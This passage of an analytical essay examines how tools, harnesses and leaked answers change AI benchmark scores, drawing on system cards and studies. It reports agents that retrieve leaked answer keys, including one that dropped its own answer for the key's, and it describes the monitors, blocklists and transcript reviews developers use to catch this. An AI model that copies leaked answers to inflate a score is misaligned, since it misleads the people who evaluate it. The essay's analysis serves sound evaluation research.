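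Anthropic's Fable 5 gives a rough idea of how far scores move for such reasons. It has the same weights as Mythos 5 but stricter safeguards, and it scored 57.8% without tools and 63.8% with them, about a point lower than Mythos 5 each time. An outside test put Fable 5 at 53%. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model refused 9% of the questions in that test. If the testers marked those as wrong, it scored about 58% on the questions it answered, close to Anthropic's 57.8%. Differences of a point or two between the tool gains in the table therefore mean little.

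### Python on a mathematics contest

The effect of code alone is clearest on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. The 2025 contest had 30 problems, each with a whole-number answer, and contestants may not use calculators. OpenAI reported its two models' scores with Python when it launched them, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists scores with and without code execution for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

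| Model | Without tools | With Python | Tool gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 88.9% | 98.4% | 9.5 | 86% |
| o4-mini | 92.7% | 99.5% | 6.8 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% | 100% | 5.0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.0% | 100% | 13.0 | 100% |

Python removed 86% of o3's errors here, whereas browsing and Python together removed 6% of its errors on Humanity's Last Exam. The weights were the same, so most of this difference must come from the questions.

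One of the contest's easier problems shows why. It asks for the sum of all number bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. A student would rewrite the two numbers as b + 7 and 9b + 7, notice that b + 7 must then divide 56, and find the bases 21 and 49, which add up to 70. With Python, the model only needs to translate the question:

```python
print(sum(b for b in range(10, 1000) if (9*b + 7) % (b + 7) == 0))
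```

The program prints 70. This doesn't prove that no base above 999 works, but the contest requires only the number. The model no longer needs the student's insight about 56, but it still has to understand what a number base is and turn the condition into code. Many AIME problems suit this approach because they involve counting or searching through a limited set of cases.

OpenAI warned readers not to compare scores with Python to those of models without tools, because access to a computer makes the contest meaningfully easier. The warning is right for rankings, since it would be unfair to place o4-mini with Python above a model that had no tools. The 99.5% score is also not evidence that o4-mini would beat a contestant under contest rules. But the warning doesn't apply to comparing o4-mini's own scores with and without Python, because the difference measures how much easier Python makes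 the contest for that model.

The result fits the idea of unlocking quite well, since Python contains no answers to contest problems and the model had to know a method and express it correctly. But the evidence is thin, because o3 missed on average only a little over three of the 30 problems without tools, so its whole gain comes from about three problems. With Python, both OpenAI models also scored 100% by a consensus of eight answers. Scores this close to the maximum can't measure how much more the tool could have helped.

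### One simple tool on figures and charts

Anthropic's document on Opus 4.6 also compares scores with and without tools on questions about images, and these comparisons are in one way better controlled than those for Humanity's Last Exam. The company tested two models without tools and then with a tool that only crops the picture. It used the same effort setting each time and averaged the scores over five runs.

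| Test | Opus 4.5, without → with | Share of errors removed | Opus 4.6, without → with | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures from biology papers (FigQA) | 56.6% → 69.4% | 29% | 58.0% → 78.3% | 48% |
| Scientific charts (CharXiv) | 65.7% → 68.7% | 9% | 68.5% → 77.4% | 28% |
| University-level questions with images (MMMU-Pro) | 70.6% → 73.9% | 11% | 73.9% → 77.3% | 13% |

On the biology figures, the two models scored almost the same without the tool, but Opus 4.6 led by 9 points with it. Human experts score 77% on the same questions, so the tool took Opus 4.6 from well below the experts to slightly above them. The tool was no better for the newer model, so Opus 4.6 had evidently become better at using it. A test without tools would have shown almost none of that improvement.

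This supports half of the claim about hidden ability. Scores without tools can badly understate what a model can do with them. But Opus 4.5 had the same tool and largely lacked the ability that Opus 4.6 showed, so the ability was new rather than hidden in the older model. Some of the gain may also come from image detail that cropping restored, as in Cui and colleagues' tests.

### Which subjects gain most

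OpenAI reported that deep research improved on o1 most in chemistry, the humanities and social sciences, and mathematics, but it gave no numbers by subject. The comparison again combines the effects of a newer model, tools and training.

Scores in the three subjects probably improved for different reasons. A question about an ancient inscription or a particular reaction may depend on a specialist publication, which search can find. Search helps less in mathematics, where longer reasoning and Python help more. Mathematics also makes up about two-fifths of the exam, so a better reasoning model can raise the total score a lot without looking anything up. This fits the finding that most of the jump from o1 to deep research came from the newer model. Testing this explanation would require scores by subject for one model with and without tools, which the launch documents don't provide.

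### Errors in the answer key

When the answer key is wrong, a model loses a mark for a correct answer. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, suggested that around 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. Phan and colleagues partly replicated the finding and later launched HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they update regularly.

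Errors of this kind may lower research agents' scores the most. An agent that finds the paper correcting a question writer's misconception will lose the mark, while a model answering from memory may get it by sharing the misconception. In chemistry and biology, the gain from tools measured with the official answer key may therefore be too low.

In the largest audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions and their answers. They also ran several leading models eight times on each question to see where the models disagreed with the answer key. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to the faulty ones, and a final group of reviewers settled on corrected versions of 1,143. The remaining 689 are uncertain but not necessarily wrong, as many need rare expertise or depend on conventions that specialists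 dispute.

The team's 1,143 repairs include corrections to unclear questions and faulty worked solutions as well as to wrong answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If the whole improvement came from those questions, they would make up between about a sixth and a third of the exam.

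The size of this effect is somewhat uncertain. The auditors used models' answers to help find suspicious questions and propose repairs, which could have biased the new answer key towards the answers models tend to give. They also work at Alibaba, which develops its own models. However, experts made the final decisions, and FutureHouse had already found a similar error rate in two subjects.

Correcting the key thus changed scores about as much as adding tools did for most of the models in the table. Errors in the key could also explain the apparent decline in tool gains. With tools, the five strongest Claude models all scored between 63.6% and 65.0%, although their scores without tools ranged from 56.6% to 60.9%, as would be expected if they were approaching a ceiling. A faulty key would produce such a ceiling, but the models also share a developer and much of a harness, so they may simply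 fail on the same hard questions.

If, pessimistically, 30% of the questions can't be answered correctly according to the key, a perfect model would score 70%. On the official count, tools removed 22% of Opus 4.6's errors and 10% of Fable 5.1's. If only avoidable errors are counted, the figures become 44% (13.1 of 30 points) and 45% (4.1 of 9.1 points), and the decline from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.1 disappears. With a ceiling of 85%, the decline would be proportionally smaller than on the official count, from 29% to 17%. The choice of ceiling hardly matters for o3, which scored far below all of them.

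Small differences between models that score above 60% therefore don't show which one is better at expert questions or gains more from its tools. A score close to 100% on the original answer key would be a warning sign, since a system could reach it only by reproducing the key's wrong answers.

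## Browsing on and off in OpenAI's safety tests, and the problem of leaked answers

Faulty answer keys make research agents look weaker than they are, but an agent with a browser may look stronger than it is if it finds the test questions and their answers online. OpenAI ran into this problem in early 2025 while checking whether deep research was safe to release. It ran the model with and without browsing on about a dozen tests and published the results in the system card. On the technical tests, the model could run commands either way, so the comparison isolates the effect of web access better than most exam scores do.

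OpenAI tested two versions of the model. One was for research only and lacked the final safety training, and OpenAI adjusted its settings and tools by hand for some of the runs without browsing. The scores below are for the released version, which OpenAI tested without those adjustments.

### The hacking contests

In a capture-the-flag contest, competitors try to recover a secret string of text, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable computer system. OpenAI selected over 100 public challenges and sorted them by the skill they require. It gave the model 16 attempts at each and used the results to calculate pass@12, the rate at which at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. OpenAI also checked that every challenge could be solved without the web.

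| Level | Without browsing | With browsing | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 10 | 56% |
| College | 55% | 91% | 36 | 80% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 23 | 43% |

At the two harder levels, these gains are far larger than the 3 to 13 points that tools typically add on Humanity's Last Exam. But in many attempts the model had found write-ups of the same challenge, which would not exist for a new one. In these write-ups, past competitors explained their solution and sometimes gave the flag itself.

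OpenAI therefore removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions and recalculated the success rate. It used pass@1 because some challenges no longer had 12 valid attempts.

| Level | With browsing, all attempts | With browsing, leaks removed | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% | 3.8 |
| College | 56.8% | 39% | 17.8 |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% | 11.9 |

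The lower rates are within the margin of error of the model's rates without browsing. OpenAI concluded that leaks were the main reason browsing had seemed to help.

Repeated attempts magnify the effect of a leak. If the model has a 20% chance of finding a write-up in each attempt, it has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.8^12) of finding one at least once in 12 attempts. This may be why browsing added 36 points to the college-level pass@12 score, while removing the leaks lowered the single-attempt rate by only 18 points.

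Even without browsing, deep research scored nearly three times as high as o1 on the college challenges, although o1 took a slightly older version of the test. Most of the real progress on this test therefore came from the newer model and its training.

### What the filter can miss

OpenAI left the affected attempts out of the calculation instead of counting them as failures, which makes a large difference. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts and finds a hint in 40 of them. It succeeds in 36 of those 40 and in 24 of the other 60, so its raw success rate is 60%. Leaving out the 40 attempts gives 24 out of 60, or 40%, while counting them as failures gives 24 out of 100, or 24%. Leaving them out is fairer, because the model might have solved some of those challenges without the hint.

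Excluding attempts in which the model found a write-up assumes that the remaining attempts are similar to the excluded ones, which is doubtful. Some challenges have more write-ups than others, so excluding attempts changes the mix of challenges. Attempts at the same challenge can also differ, because a run that goes well may finish before the model looks for help, while a run that gets stuck is more likely to reach a write-up and be excluded. The success rate for the remaining attempts would then be too high, and browsing would have helped even less than that rate suggests.

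Deciding what counts as a leak also takes judgement. Opening a published solution and copying the flag is a clear case, but a model may also come across part of a write-up or a challenge's source code without looking for the solution. OpenAI didn't count write-ups of different challenges as leaks. It doesn't say whether people or another model sorted the attempts, and any unrecognised hints stayed in the results.

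The margin of error is also unreliable. OpenAI estimated it by resampling the model's attempts at a fixed set of challenges, which ignores the role of chance in which challenges were chosen. The company acknowledges that this can make the margin too narrow for small sets, and with a little over 100 challenges spread over three levels, the true margin is probably wide. The data are therefore compatible with either no benefit from browsing or a benefit of several points.

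The filter also can't detect write-ups the model memorized in training. The challenges were public, so the model may have learned some of their write-ups this way, which would raise its scores with and without browsing.

### Tests that browsing hardly changed

On most of the other tests, browsing made little difference.

| Test | Questions published? | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
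| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 68% | 68% |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | Yes | 11% | 11% |
| Laboratory-protocol questions | Adapted from a published set | 27% | 28% |
| WMDP (biology questions) | Yes | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI job-interview questions, multiple choice | No | 76% | 78% |

Publishing a test's answers evidently doesn't always inflate the scores of models that can browse. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from real open-source projects, and the original programmers' repairs are online, as are answers to the MLE-bench contests. Browsing added nothing on either test, possibly because these answers are harder to reuse than a flag. A model can copy a flag as soon as it sees one, but a software repair has to fit the files the model is working on and pass a set of tests. Those files also contain most of what the model needs, so it has less reason to search.

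Deep research even scored lower with browsing than without it on the coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews and on the programming tasks in SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid freelance work.

The best evidence that browsing helps comes from two sets of unpublished biology questions. OpenAI reports that browsing raised the score by 4 points on the first, a test of tacit knowledge, which specialists usually pick up from practice or from colleagues. Browsing also helped on the second, a set of 350 questions with images. OpenAI attributes that gain to useful information the model found, since no page with the answers existed.

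These gains are small, and even so may slightly overstate what browsing adds. OpenAI had trained deep research with a browser, so its scores without one may understate its ability, as with Bai and colleagues' maths model. But OpenAI chose the tests to look for dangerous abilities, and many of them depend more on skill than on facts found on a web page. Search would help far more than these tests suggest if someone asked a research agent to compare the pension rules of six countries.

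### How often agents find exam answers

The effect of leaks on a score depends on how many questions they affect and how much they help on each:

Inflation = share of questions with a leak × (accuracy with the leak − accuracy without it)

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, gave three of Perplexity's search agents Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The researchers logged every web address the agents retrieved and flagged addresses on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, that contained the name of the test.

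The agents retrieved a flagged copy for about 3.4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, 1% on SimpleQA and 2 to 4% on GPQA. In one transcript, the agent detected that its own answer differed from the uploaded key and gave the key's answer instead.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Perplexity's most thorough agent, Sonar Deep Research, scored about 20 points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, these leaks raised the score on the whole exam by about half a point (3.4% × 15).

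They also varied what the agents could search. Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with normal search as with none, and blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of that gain. Limiting the agents to pages dated before the exam's release lowered the scores further, but they stayed well above the scores without search. Pages that old can't have copied the exam, so a good part of the gain must have come from something other than leaked answers.

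The extra drop from the date limit is harder to interpret. Later pages may have contained leaked answers that the check for Hugging Face missed, or useful new information. The filter also depends on the dates recorded for each page, which are sometimes missing. And an old page can still reveal the answer if the question writer took the question from it.

Han and colleagues also tried agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. They suspect these agents' tools could not read the site's dataset previews. The 3.4% rate therefore applies to Perplexity's agents in mid-2025, and other agents may have found leaks on other sites.

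### Opening the pages

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked the contents of the pages agents found, because a web address shows only that an agent came close to a leak. They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba whose every step researchers can read, on six sets of medical questions. They distinguished between search results that point to test material, pages that contain the question's wording, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. Another model classified whether each page revealed the answer. On the one set where people had fully checked the results, it caught 83% of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

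The table shows the agent's scores with search off and on, and its leak rate, which is the share of questions for which it found a page with the answer. The leak rates are calculated from counts that Wang and colleagues published.

| Question set | Search off | Search on | Gain (points) | Questions with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 | 2.7% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 | 7.7% |
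| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 medical questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 | 3.0% |

MedMCQA was by far the worst affected. Its questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, and exam-preparation sites and forums have copied them widely. The agent answered about 95% of the leaked questions correctly. Its normal rate without search was about 72%. If it would otherwise have answered the leaked questions at that rate, the leaks added a little over 5 points, or about a third of the 15-point gain.

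Leaks explain much less of the gain on the two hardest sets. The agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so they account for at most 2 of the 9.4 points gained. On MedXpertQA, they account for at most 0.9 of 12.2 points. These limits would be higher if the judge missed some leaks, but even if it missed half, most of the gain on both sets would remain.

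Wang and colleagues put the inflation on Humanity's Last Exam higher, at up to 4%. That figure matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those where no search result pointed to test material (20.8%). But such results did not reliably help, because on two of the six sets the agent did worse on the questions where they appeared. Questions with and without such results may also differ in difficulty, so 2 points is the better upper limit for the leaks that Wang and colleagues detected.

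A high leak rate may barely affect a model's score if the model already knows the answers. For 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing the question and its answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much. Reporting only the 60% leak rate would make the score seem far less trustworthy than it is.

Restricting an agent to reputable sources doesn't always prevent leaks either. Valyu, a commercial agent that seems to search curated collections, found no leaked answers on the same 100 questions. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in the medical database PubMed, its leak rate was 78%.

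### Blocklists, monitors and re-grading

The simplest defence is to block the sites where answers appear. OpenAI did this when it tested deep research on GAIA, after finding that answers to the test had leaked widely online. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the full 27-entry blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam. The software rejects any search result or page whose address contains one of the entries. The list covers all of Hugging Face, the exam's own site and several homework-help sites, along with individual pages such as one post on X, one discussion on Hacker News and a few blog articles.

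When a blocklist names individual pages, somebody has to find each leak before the software can block it. Broader entries, such as one for Hugging Face, also block documentation that an agent could legitimately use.

Developers therefore also check what the model read. OpenAI had a reasoning model examine every o3 attempt made with browsing. This monitor looked for pages whose main purpose was to give the exact answer to the question, such as a leaked answer key. It allowed any source that a diligent person might consult, even if it happened to contain the answer. OpenAI counted every suspicious attempt as wrong.

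In most of those attempts, the exact solution was on several websites unrelated to Humanity's Last Exam, so a list of sites that host or discuss the exam would have missed them. Some question writers may have reused existing problems, or other people may have posted the same problems independently.

Anthropic's review of Opus 4.6 used a somewhat narrower rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read all the transcripts and flagged those where the model seemed to have taken an answer from a source that directly discussed the exam. People checked the flagged cases and marked the confirmed ones as wrong. For Mythos Preview's run on Phan and colleagues' exam, Anthropic again used a blocklist and a review of every transcript, this time with Opus 4.6 as the reviewer. An answer taken from a page that solved the same problem without mentioning the exam could pass this review, although OpenAI's monitor should have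 caught it. Leaked answers may therefore inflate the tool gains of the two companies' models by different amounts.

Even a careful review misses some cases of cheating. Shortly after publishing the Opus 4.6 results, Anthropic improved its detection, found three more instances among the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and corrected the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

Counting suspicious attempts as wrong can understate a model's ability, because the model might have answered correctly without the leak. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had also reached some BrowseComp answers in unintended ways. When Anthropic re-ran 11 such problems with the leaks removed, the model still solved eight. Re-running a question with the leak blocked is therefore fairer than automatically marking it wrong. If a monitor marks 2% of all answers wrong and the model could have solved three-quarters of those questions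 without the leak, the published score is 1.5 percentage points too low. OpenAI's rule may have made o3's small gain from tools look even smaller.

Another method is to compare the text an agent retrieved with the solutions. *Agent2World* (2025) describes a system whose agents, including one that searches the web, write programs that simulate an environment. It reports that no run of ten consecutive words or symbols appeared in both the retrieved pages and the correct program for any of 32 tasks on one test and 18 on another. This check works for long programs, where copying would probably leave an identical passage. It would not detect a reworded solution or a leaked answer that is a single number or name.

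Two older safeguards offer little protection. Test makers often include a unique marker string in their files so that developers can exclude those files from training data, and some require users to request access before downloading a test. Han and colleagues found that other people had uploaded open copies of restricted tests, sometimes after deleting the marker. They asked for several copies to be taken down or restricted, but new ones can appear at any time.

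Outsiders can't easily check for leaks in closed products. A commercial agent typically shows its final report and a list of sources, but not its full sequence of searches or the text it read. For Gemini Deep Research, Wang and colleagues had to work from the list of pages it had visited. They could tell that an answer was on a page, but not whether the model had used it.

### How much of the gains remains

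A combination of blocking and transcript review works fairly well on Humanity's Last Exam. The published scores of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models already exclude the leaks these checks caught, but the checks may have missed some. A pessimistic assumption is that undetected leaks still inflate each score with tools by 2 points, the most that detected leaks could have added for Tongyi Deep Research. The tool gain of Opus 4.6 would then fall from 13 points to 11, o3's from 4.6 to 2.6, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 4.1 to 2.1. Leaks are therefore unlikely to explain the larger gains on this exam, but they could account for about half of the smallest ones.

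On the hacking contests, little or none of the gain from browsing remained once OpenAI removed the leaked answers. On MedMCQA, perhaps two-thirds of the gain remained, so no single correction will work for every score. Scores are most suspect when the test is old and widely copied, when its answers are short enough to copy, and when the score counts the best of many attempts.

Leaks can also make the measured gain from tools too small. A model that learned test answers in training scores higher without tools, which leaves less for search to add. Fan, Wang and colleagues, in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), found that search agents could answer up to 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without tools, a surprisingly high share for questions that earlier models had failed. Newer models may know more, or they may have seen leaked questions in training. Either way, a BrowseComp score no longer measures search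 ability alone.

Questions that have never been online avoid most of these problems, and OpenAI called them the gold standard in its system card. But outsiders can't check a secret test, and some of its questions may still leak, as OpenAI admits its interview questions may have. Another option is to have the model search a fixed collection of documents, which testers can check for answers beforehand. For tests on the open web, developers could publish the scores before and after removing leaks, as OpenAI did for the hacking contests, so readers can see how much the correction changes the score.

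## Experiments that vary the tools or the training

A fixed collection of documents helps keep leaked answers out of a search test. It also allows controlled experiments, in which a tester changes the search engine but not the model, or the reverse.

### One collection, two ways of searching it

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a collection of this kind for BrowseComp. BrowseComp supplies questions and answers but not the pages that prove the answers, so the team gave o3 each question with its answer and had it look for pages supporting every clue. They dropped the question if o3 gave up or a page would not download. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages clue by clue and looking for replacements, and 830 of the original 1,266 questions passed. To make the search hard, the team split each question into about seven simpler queries, ran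 them through Google and kept the results as decoys. The finished collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of about six evidence documents and 76 decoys per question.

An agent taking this test sends queries to a retriever, a program that ranks the documents, and sees the first 512 tokens of each of the top five. One retriever, BM25, scores documents by the words they share with the query. Another, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, is a neural network that turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. It can find a match when the wording differs, which matters here because BrowseComp's questions describe things without naming them. When the query is the whole question, BM25's top five results contain on average 1.2% of the evidence documents, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B's contain 14.5%.

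The table shows how the results changed when the team swapped one retriever for the other. Qwen3-32B is an open-weight general reasoning model, and Search-R1 is an open-weight model of the same size that was trained to search.

| Model | With BM25 | With Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 | 32% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 | 28% |
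| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 22.4 | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 9.6 | 12% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 6.9 | 7% |
| Search-R1 | 3.9% | 10.4% | 6.5 | 7% |

GPT-5 gained 14 points when a good search tool replaced a poor one, with the same weights and instructions. It searched slightly less, 21.7 times per question instead of 23.2, so more searching can't explain the gain. Few experiments isolate the effect of a tool this cleanly, but this one doesn't show how GPT-5 would have done without search.

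The gain might also be smaller on the open web. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the collection to 9.8 million documents, the better retriever's advantage shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7 for Qwen3-32B and from 6.5 to 3.6 for Search-R1. They tested the larger collection only with these two weak models, and a stronger model might have kept more of the advantage.

### Search engines and budgets on the live web

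OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* reports a similar experiment from 2026 on the live web. OpenRouter sells access to models and search engines, so a finding that more searching pays off suits its business. It kept the model fixed and varied the search engine and the number of turns in which the model could search. These are its results for Claude Opus 5:

| Search engine | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
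| Perplexity | 35.8% | 66.5% | 89.0% |
| Parallel | 30.8% | 57.8% | 86.3% |
| Exa | 29.4% | 52.5% | 82.2% |

The turn budget mattered much more than the choice of search engine. With Perplexity, increasing the budget from one turn to 25 added 53 points and raised the cost per question from 14 cents to 99 cents. The gap between the best and worst engines shrank from 14 points at five turns to 7 at 25, so more searching partly makes up for a weaker engine.

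The gain from a larger budget may look bigger than it is, because a model with a small budget can run out of steps before it answers. In a sample run that OpenRouter published, the model had to identify a comic character, Plastic Man, from a few clues. It used its only step on two broad searches and stopped without answering, which counted as wrong. If many short runs ended this way, the one-turn scores understate what the model could have answered with a guess. Memory can instead inflate the scores, since some search agents can answer over 40% of BrowseComp questions without any tools.

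Small differences in the table mean little, because OpenRouter ran different numbers of questions for different configurations. The 95% confidence interval for the top score, 86.2% to 91.3%, includes Parallel's result.

Model rankings also change with the number of search turns allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 by about 10 points with one turn of Perplexity search but lost by 7 points with 25 turns. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 77% with 25 turns at under 8 cents a question, which is higher than Opus 5 scored with five turns at 51 cents. However, OpenRouter tested that DeepSeek setup on only 100 questions.

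In all these runs, the models saw only excerpts from search results and could not open pages or run code. Opus 5 scored 90.8% in the table OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, so a fuller set of tools may add very little for this model once it can search 25 times. GPT-5.6 Sol has more to gain, since it scored 90.4% in OpenAI's table and 82.4% in OpenRouter's best run. However, OpenAI used each model's best score across all reasoning settings.

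### Actions written as code

A harness also determines how a model calls its tools. Most early agents wrote each request as a small block of JSON, a standard format for structured data, and waited for the result before writing the next. The alternative is to let the model write a program that calls the tools. *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's deep research capabilities*, an article in The Decoder, reproduces an example in which an agent compares the price of a smartphone in several countries. The agent needs a separate step for each exchange rate, price and tax when it uses JSON, but it can do everything in a single loop when it writes code.

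Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) describes an attempt to copy OpenAI's product in 24 hours, using a simple text browser and a file reader. The agent scored 55.15% on the public part of GAIA when it wrote its actions as code, and 33% when it wrote them as JSON in the same setup. Changing the format of the actions made a difference of 22 points, which is larger than the gain from tools for any model in the full-exam table for Humanity's Last Exam.

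Hugging Face's explanation is that models have seen a lot of code in training and that code expresses long sequences of actions more naturally than JSON. A program can also store a result, such as an image, in a variable and use it several steps later. But Hugging Face was promoting its own software library for agents that write code, and a team in a hurry may have put less care into the JSON version. The result also comes from a single comparison on one test.

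A more careful comparison, *OPENSAC* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, October 2026), found a much smaller effect. The researchers gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex a library for writing whole searches as programs. A program can send a batch of queries, merge the results, download the promising pages, save them in full and show the model only selected passages. In one run, the agent had to collect six monthly labour statistics for four US states over half a year. It searched for the data series in one batch, downloaded the official figures in another, and used code to sort them into a table of 24 rows.

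The researchers ran the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with this library and with Codex's built-in search:

| | Built-in search | Search written as code |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, accuracy | 82.3% | 85.2% |
| BrowseComp, time per question | 473 seconds | 330 seconds |
| BrowseComp, model cost per question | 14.3 cents | 9.1 cents |
| WideSearch, score | 60.6% | 59.8% |
| WideSearch, time per task | 767 seconds | 540 seconds |

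WideSearch tests whether an agent can fill in a large table correctly. The accuracy differences could easily be due to chance. On BrowseComp, the program-writing agent got 14 questions right that the other missed, and missed nine that the other got right. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would turn up about 40% of the time. The savings are more convincing, since the program-writing agent took about 30% less time on both tests and used 38% fewer tokens on BrowseComp. They don't all come from writing code, however, because the two versions also used different search services. The cost figures also leave out what those services charge.

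Newer models may have become good at making one request at a time, which would leave less for code to improve. The two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this, but Hugging Face's 22 points are a poor guide to what code actions would add to a model from late 2026.

Liu and colleagues also checked the saved runs for leaked answers. They excluded 31 of 200 BrowseComp questions because the agent had come across the test's answers in at least one of its two runs. A model can find the answers by searching even if, as OpenRouter argues, BrowseComp is hard to shortcut through memorisation. Some of the benefit of 25 turns over one could therefore come from a better chance of finding leaked answers.

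### More searches and more agents

When OpenAI launched deep research, it published a curve showing that the agent's pass rate on expert-level tasks rose with the maximum number of tool calls. OpenAI attributed the rise to the model browsing more and thinking more about what it had found. The curve can't separate these two effects, because a model that stops searching early also has less to think about.

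Chen and colleagues measured the same effect with gpt-oss, a pair of downloadable OpenAI models with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. With the better retriever, the smaller model scored 13.4%, 29.9% and 34.6% on the three settings and made about 2, 14 and 24 searches per question. Moving from low to medium added about 12 searches and 16.5 points, while moving from medium to high added about 10 searches and 4.7 points. On high, the smaller model also beat the larger one on low, which scored 24.9% despite being six times the size. More computation at answer time can evidently make up for a good deal of model size on this kind of task.

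Another way to use more computation is to run several agents at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from 2025, describes a lead agent that plans the work and sends out helpers, typically three to five, to search in parallel. Each helper has its own context window, the limited text a model can work from at one time, and sends back only a condensed result. On an internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 helpers did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. This improvement is relative, so it could be a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group succeeded by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched one after another and failed.

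Anthropic believes that such systems work mainly because they use enough tokens. In its analysis of BrowseComp results, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%.

The 80% figure depends on which runs went into the analysis, so it doesn't measure the share of ability that comes from computing. If token use varied enormously and the models were all fairly capable, tokens would explain most of the variation in performance, even though a much weaker model would have failed at any budget. Anthropic's own comparison of two models shows how much the choice of model matters, since replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

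Token use also makes the gain from teamwork hard to interpret. Anthropic's single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its groups of agents used about 15 times as many. A fair comparison would give one agent nearly four times its usual token budget, or let it make several independent attempts with a vote at the end. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 90.2% gain came from dividing up the work and how much came from doing more of it.

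Some of the gains in Anthropic's system came from simpler changes. After an agent tried out a badly described tool dozens of times and rewrote its description, later agents finished their tasks 40% faster. Early versions also sometimes started 50 helper agents for a simple question, until the developers wrote rules on how much work to put into each kind of question.

### Remembering earlier reasoning

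Changes to memory can matter even more than changes to search. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and people can solve every game. ARC Prize, which runs the test, compares two harnesses for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

In the standard harness, the model can carry notes from one step to the next but loses the rest of its reasoning. The other harness keeps that hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the conversation when it gets long. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. These scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is large at every setting.

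| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Neither harness gave the model a search engine, a place to run code or new facts about the games, so the gain comes from letting the model keep what it had already worked out. Extra computing doesn't explain the gain, because the runs that kept the reasoning were cheaper at every setting. At high effort they cost about $19,000 instead of $41,000, and on games solved with both harnesses they used 49% fewer tokens. Without its earlier reasoning, the model presumably had to work out its conclusions again.

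This is among the best evidence that a harness can hide an ability the model already has. A tester using the standard harness would have concluded that GPT-6 Astra fails over a third of the test. But the standard harness caused the handicap, and removing it is different from adding a tool the model never had. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and now reports both scores.

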